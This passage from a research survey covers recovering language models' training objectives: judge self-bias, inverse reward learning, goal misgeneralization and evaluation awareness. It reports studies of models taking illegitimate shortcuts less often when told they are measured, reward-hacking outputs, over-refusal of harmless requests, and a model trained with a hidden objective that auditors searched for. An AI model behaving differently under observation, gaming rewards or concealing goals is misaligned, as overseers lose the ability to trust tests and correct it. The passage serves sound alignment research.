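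Training on consistent choices can also help a model predict people whose choices aren't fully consistent. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, trained a forecasting model, not a language model, on simulated shoppers whose purchases satisfied Afriat's conditions. They used it to predict the choices of 154 people in an experiment, only 20 of whom satisfied those conditions. The training reduced the prediction error by 31% for the next choice and by 17% to 18% over longer periods.

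### Errors the judge and the trained model share

Consistency tests can't detect an error that a judge makes every time. One such error is favouring text that resembles the judge's own, which matters especially when the judge and the model being trained are closely related.

Suppose a judge adds c log π_ref(y|x) to the quality q of a response, so that it favours whatever the reference policy was already likely to write. Substituting this reward into the exact solution for the trained policy gives

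π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + c/β) exp(q/β).

With c = β = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so training turns odds of 2 to 1 between two equally good openings into odds of 4 to 1. If the developer then uses the trained model as both the new reference policy and the new judge, the odds become 16 to 1. The KL penalty is meant to discourage responses that the reference policy rarely produces, so it offers little protection against an error that favours common responses.

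Most measurements of language-model judges' bias towards their own or their family's output find a modest effect. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges from the Gemma and Llama families favoured their own family's output by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points compared with other judges, while a Qwen judge disfavoured its own by 2.8 points. *CAREBench* (2026) found judges slightly more lenient towards their own family's responses across 7,489 safety judgements. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared judges with reference judgements instead of with each other, and found that two reasoning models also overrated their own responses.

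How researchers measure self-preference affects which errors they find. *PRIMEAPE* measures how much more a judge favours a related model than people do, then subtracts the same figure for unrelated judges. If a judge favours the related model by 8 points more than people do, and unrelated judges favour it by 6 points more, the self-preference is 2 points. The subtraction isolates self-preference, but a policy trained on that judge's feedback would be exposed to the full 8 points. A panel of judges from different families wouldn't remove the 6 points they share, just as averaging reward models doesn't remove an error they have in common.

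A preference for longer responses appears to be one of these shared errors. The same benchmark compared 12 judges with human annotators. Between 5 and 12 of the judges, depending on the criterion and language, favoured the longer response more often than the annotators did.

### Is model feedback worse than human feedback?

When people give the feedback, a reward model trained on their labels usually scores the policy's outputs, so a fair comparison has to include that model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, preference models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of evaluations when comparing responses that differed in one superficial feature. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. So collecting labels from people doesn't ensure that the policy trains on a reward that matches their judgement.

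In 2023, Harrison Lee and co-authors at Google compared policies trained on labels from people with policies trained on labels from a language model. In summarisation, human evaluators preferred the trained policy's summaries to the original model's 73% of the time with human feedback and 71% with model feedback. In a test of harmless dialogue, the evaluators rated 76% of responses as harmless after training on human feedback and 88% after training on model feedback.

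Model feedback was about as good as human feedback or better in these tasks. But Lee and co-authors used older models on short texts, and people judged the results. If the model giving feedback and the human evaluators both overrated confident or agreeable answers, that error would look like an improvement. Researchers would need tasks with known answers to detect it, like Yang and colleagues' legal documents.

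## Can the objective of a trained model be read from its behaviour?

Training on feedback from people or a language model produces a new agent, whose "objective" can mean three things. The training reward is the score that developers used to train the model. A behavioural reward is one that the model's responses would maximise, and an observer infers it from those responses. An internal goal is something represented inside the model that it uses to choose between responses.

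In the self-heating reactor, all three can coincide. An observer who knows the dynamics can recover the engineer's cost, 3x² + u² (up to scale), from the gain of 3. If the controller works out its action from that cost at every moment, it also contains the cost. But a simpler controller could store only the gain and multiply. The two controllers behave identically until someone fits a new heater and updates the equations, after which only the controller that uses the cost changes its gain.

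Classical theory could treat these meanings as one because its agent solved a stated problem. Training adjusts a network until its responses score well, and many mechanisms can produce such responses. The trained model might compare outcomes with a goal, or it might have a large collection of habits that happened to score well on the training prompts.

### Recovering a known training reward

Researchers can check an inferred reward if they trained the model themselves. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then looked for a reward that scored the trained model's non-toxic text above the original model's toxic text. This inferred reward was a weighted sum of the numbers the original model computes when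 it reads a text.

The recovered rewards correctly classified 84% of labelled test sentences as toxic or non-toxic for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one, slightly better than the training reward. A faithful copy of the training reward would have repeated its mistakes, so the higher accuracy is a good result for a toxicity detector but not evidence of faithful recovery. The researchers had also chosen in advance to contrast toxic with non-toxic text, whereas an auditor of an unfamiliar model would have to guess which property mattered.

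Joselowitz and colleagues saved a recovered reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these classified text about equally well but gave very different scores, some penalising toxic text heavily and others mainly rewarding harmless text. At most one of the eight can be the reward the model was trained on, though the researchers see the variety as a strength because it offers several plausible interpretations.

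They also used a recovered reward to retrain the original models. On a separate set of prompts, the smaller model's probability of producing toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the true reward. The larger model's probability changed little, from 23.7% to about 22% with either reward.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, extended this work to models with up to 8 billion parameters and inferred a range of rewards instead of one. They treated the trained model's response to each prompt as preferred to the original model's, and narrowed the range over five rounds of data. When they retrained a model on the reward from the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, drifting off topic and breaking off abruptly. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity roughly as much as the true reward, without these problems. The method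 did less well on helpfulness, where the recovered reward scored the trained model's response higher in about 73% of pairs. Using a model eight times as large raised this by less than half a percentage point.

The range is meant to show an auditor when a reward can't be trusted. Bou and colleagues found that uncertainty about a response's score rose with the response's distance from the data, with a correlation of 0.989. Much of this follows from the formula, because the variance of a weighted sum with uncertain weights depends on the squares of the features, and so tends to grow as they move away from their averages. The range covers uncertainty about the weights but assumes that the score is a weighted sum. *Learning from Failures* (2025) focuses instead on the pairs for which a recovered reward is wrong or uncertain, and adds a separate correction for them.

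### Telling a trained model from the original

Suppose the original model writes a short email to the professor half the time and a long one half the time, while the trained model writes the short one 80% of the time. An observer sees one email from each model, one short and one long, and has to guess which model wrote which. The trained model wrote the short one with probability

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 80%.

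The log odds are log 4, or 1.39. If training reached the exact KL-penalised solution with β = 0.5, the short email's reward was therefore 0.69 points higher.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use this idea to infer a reward without access to the models' probabilities. They train a network to tell one response by the trained model from four by the original. At the exact solution, the network's score is the training reward divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt. This is the log ratio from direct preference optimisation, but here a separate network computes it, and researchers can examine that network.

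Beigi and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B, trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs. They then trained the original model on each recovered reward. GPT-4 preferred the new model's responses to those of the model under study 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference. Direct preference optimisation on the same responses came slightly closer to 50%, so copying the behaviour didn't require a separate reward. The experiments didn't test whether a recovered reward predicts how the model responds to unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

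A separate reward is useful because people can look for flaws in it. Beigi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's activity into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. They looked for features that added unusually large amounts to the scores of responses known to exploit flaws in the reward. For responses that were too long, these features included restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. The combined score from such features was higher for an exploitative response than for an ordinary one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for the score that the policy had been trained to maximise. Retraining with a penalty on the features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, without reducing refusals of harmful ones.

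The method needs perhaps 100 to 500 examples of the flaw, so it is less useful for finding a flaw nobody suspects. The autoencoder's features also come from the recovered reward network, not the trained language model. They describe what distinguishes the model's text from the original's, and the model may not use anything like them when it writes.

A reward that distinguishes two sources of text may still be poor at ranking responses from one of them. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, inferred rewards that separated demonstrations written by GPT-5.1 from another model's responses. A randomly chosen demonstration scored higher than a randomly chosen response 83% of the time for answers aimed at adults and 91% for answers aimed at children. They then used the rewards to pick the best of 16 responses from the other model. A language-model judge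 preferred the chosen response to a random alternative only 58% of the time, excluding ties. The 16 responses were often similar, which may explain part of the drop.

### Inferring trade-offs without a known reward

Outside observers rarely know how a commercial model was trained. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, therefore borrowed a formula that psychologists had developed for polite speech. In one of their scenarios, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star and asks how it tasted. The model chooses among eight answers, such as "amazing" and "not amazing". The formula gives each answer the utility

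w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression.

Information measures how well the answer conveys the true rating, and kindness measures how good a rating the listener would infer from the answer. Impression measures how well the answer conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. Choices follow the softmax formula, and the researchers infer the weights and the projected balance from how often the model picks each answer.

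They applied this to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Versions that reasoned before answering projected more concern for being informative than versions that didn't. When the prompt asked a model to make the listener feel good, the inferred balance moved sharply towards kindness, more than it did in people given the same instruction. A model's behavioural reward can therefore change with its instructions.

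Murthy and colleagues had no true reward to compare against, so they tested the fitted formula on held-out choices. Its mean squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen parameters, which are a weak baseline. The held-out choices also came from the same conditions as those used for fitting, so the test gives little indication of whether a model that is frank about cakes would also be frank about a business plan.

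### When training stops early

Beigi and colleagues' link between probabilities and reward is exact only if training reached its optimum. Real training stops earlier, and it gets closer to the optimum for some responses than for others.

In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, each response has its own logit. A small step changes that logit in proportion to the response's probability times how far its reward exceeds the average. The table shows one such step for three drafts of the email, whose average reward is 0.51. The KL penalty has no effect yet because the policy still matches the reference.

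| Draft | Probability | Training reward | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology | 49% | 1 | +0.2401 |
| Long apology | 50% | 0 | −0.2550 |
| Apology with a new deadline | 1% | 2 | +0.0149 |

The draft with a new deadline has the highest reward, but training barely changes its probability because the model rarely writes it. An observer who assumed that training was complete would conclude that the short apology had the highest reward.

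An observer who knows that the model took one step of this kind can reverse the calculation. Dividing each change by the draft's probability gives 0.49, −0.51 and 1.49, which are the true rewards minus their average. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, also assume that the learner follows the gradient, and they infer a reward from a sequence of its policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) uses recorded states and actions instead of the policies. It assumes that the observer sees every state and action and knows the learning rate, which has to be small.

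*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that the learner improves by making each new policy a softmax choice based on values calculated for the previous policy. The agent that could stop or walk to state B shows why the previous policy matters. Stopping still gives a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and σ = 1. At B, the agent can now collect a reward of 2 or turn away and get nothing, and at first it does each half the time.

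Under this policy, B is worth 1.69, including 0.69 for the entropy of an even choice, so walking is worth 1.52. After one improvement, the agent walks 63% of the time and collects 88% of the time at B. An observer who knows the rewards for stopping and turning away, but thinks the agent has finished learning, will calculate that B is now worth 2.13 and walking 1.91. At that value the agent should walk 71% of the time, but she sees it walk only 63% of the time, so she concludes that walking itself has a reward of −0.39. An observer who also saw the earlier policy uses the value of 1.69 and correctly infers that walking has a reward of zero.

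Jacq and colleagues proved that a learner's two consecutive policies determine its reward up to potential shaping if the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the weight on entropy. In a grid world, they gave the observer two exact policies, which scored −19.7 and 0.72. The best policy for the inferred reward scored 5.68, the highest possible. They also tested learners that improved in other ways, giving the observer only 1,000 recorded steps per policy and the wrong entropy weight. The observer outperformed three of the four learners on average and did slightly worse than the fourth.

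A developer who keeps earlier versions of a model and a record of the training settings has much of the information these methods need. Outsiders usually see only the released versions. Even for a developer, the calculation is harder than in the email example, because a neural network has no separate logit for each response. A training step that makes short emails more likely can also change the network's answers to tax questions.

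### One training reward, different goals

A model can also earn the highest possible training reward without acquiring the goal that the reward describes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin in a platform game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent could reach it by running to the end. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end.

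An analyst who perfectly inferred this agent's training reward would have mispredicted its behaviour. The reward was for reaching the coin, so the analyst would have expected the agent to go to the coin wherever it was. Joselowitz and Beigi and their colleagues judged their methods largely by how closely the inferred rewards matched the training rewards, or reproduced their effects in new training. A method could pass both tests and still mispredict the trained model in a new setting.

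Murthy and colleagues provide related evidence from language models. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the same feedback with the same algorithms, and fitted the politeness formula at intervals during training. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. The choice of feedback moved the fitted weights of both models in the expected direction, but the models didn't converge. Qwen continued to put more weight on information and Llama more on impression. Training made only one pass through the feedback, so longer training might have brought the models closer together.

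Observations in a second environment can separate goals that coincide in the first, as with the collapsed bridge. Moving the coin was enough here, but the researchers had to think of it. A language model's training prompts may contain thousands of such coincidences, such as one between politeness and length, and an auditor can test only the ones she thinks of.

### When the model suspects a test

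Harold Zurcher made his decisions before Rust asked for the records, so being studied couldn't have influenced them. But language models often write that they think they are being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests with how they behaved in similar situations in real use. The tests covered long tasks in which a model meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond.

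All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. The usual worry is the opposite, that a model will behave well only while someone is watching. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

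These results raise a problem similar to that of the reactor operator, whose objective could be inferred from the gain only by someone who knew what the operator believed. The same response to a warning can reflect different objectives, depending on what the model takes the task to be. What a model writes about its situation is some evidence of how it understands the task, but it may leave things out, such as a suspicion that it is being tested.

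A newer model did respond to being told about a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut in 34% of runs, which fell to 7% when it was told that its behaviour was being measured. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell from 57% to 53%. The post describes the work as very tentative, and the figures come from a single test environment.

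Under softmax choice, the figures for Fable 5.2 imply that avoiding the shortcut was better than taking it by 0.7σ without the notice and by 2.6σ with it. One stable objective could produce both figures if it included doing well when measured. An analyst who left that out would infer a much stronger aversion to shortcuts from the runs with the notice than from the runs without it. The runs without the notice may not represent ordinary use either, since the model might still have suspected a test.

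Observing ordinary use avoids part of this problem, but the observer can't choose the situations, for example by moving the coin. The cases that would distinguish between two goals may be too rare to appear in the record. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, and discusses the limitations of each.

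### Predicting behaviour and looking inside

Someone deciding whether to let a model handle refunds mainly needs to know what it will do. A reward inferred from the model's behaviour can help predict this even if nothing inside the model corresponds to it, just as 3x² + u² correctly describes a controller that stores only a gain. Such a reward is also much shorter than a record of past responses, and Beigi and colleagues' method needs only samples from the model before and after training. If the model has a collection of habits and no single goal, a reward that fits them may still be the most useful short description.

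Researchers can test such a description by checking whether it predicts new behaviour better than past behaviour alone does. In Jin and colleagues' simulation, an inferred cost function passed this test when the planning horizon changed, but that controller did minimise a cost function. For a language model, researchers could infer a reward from one set of situations, predict the model's choices in a very different set, and compare the errors with those of a second model trained only to imitate the first. Joselowitz, Beigi, Murthy and their colleagues did not report this comparison. Until someone does, it is unclear how far rewards inferred from language models can be trusted outside the situations used to infer them.

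Evidence from inside a model could help where its behaviour fits several goals. In the platform game, researchers might find that the agent's choice of direction depends on the position of the end wall and not on the coin. They could then predict what the agent would do in levels where the coin is away from the wall, before seeing it play one. Internal evidence might also show that a model represents its situation as a possible test, even when its output doesn't mention one.

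Finding a concept inside a model doesn't show that the model pursues it. A model trained to avoid toxic text has to recognise toxicity, and so does one trained to produce it. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change the internal representation and check whether the model's choices change as expected if it had the supposed goal. This test also depends on correctly identifying what each part of the process represents, as Armstrong and Mindermann warned.

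In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and co-authors at Anthropic trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them about this objective. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its responses, and did not find it. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the comparison doesn't show how much access to the model's internals contributed.
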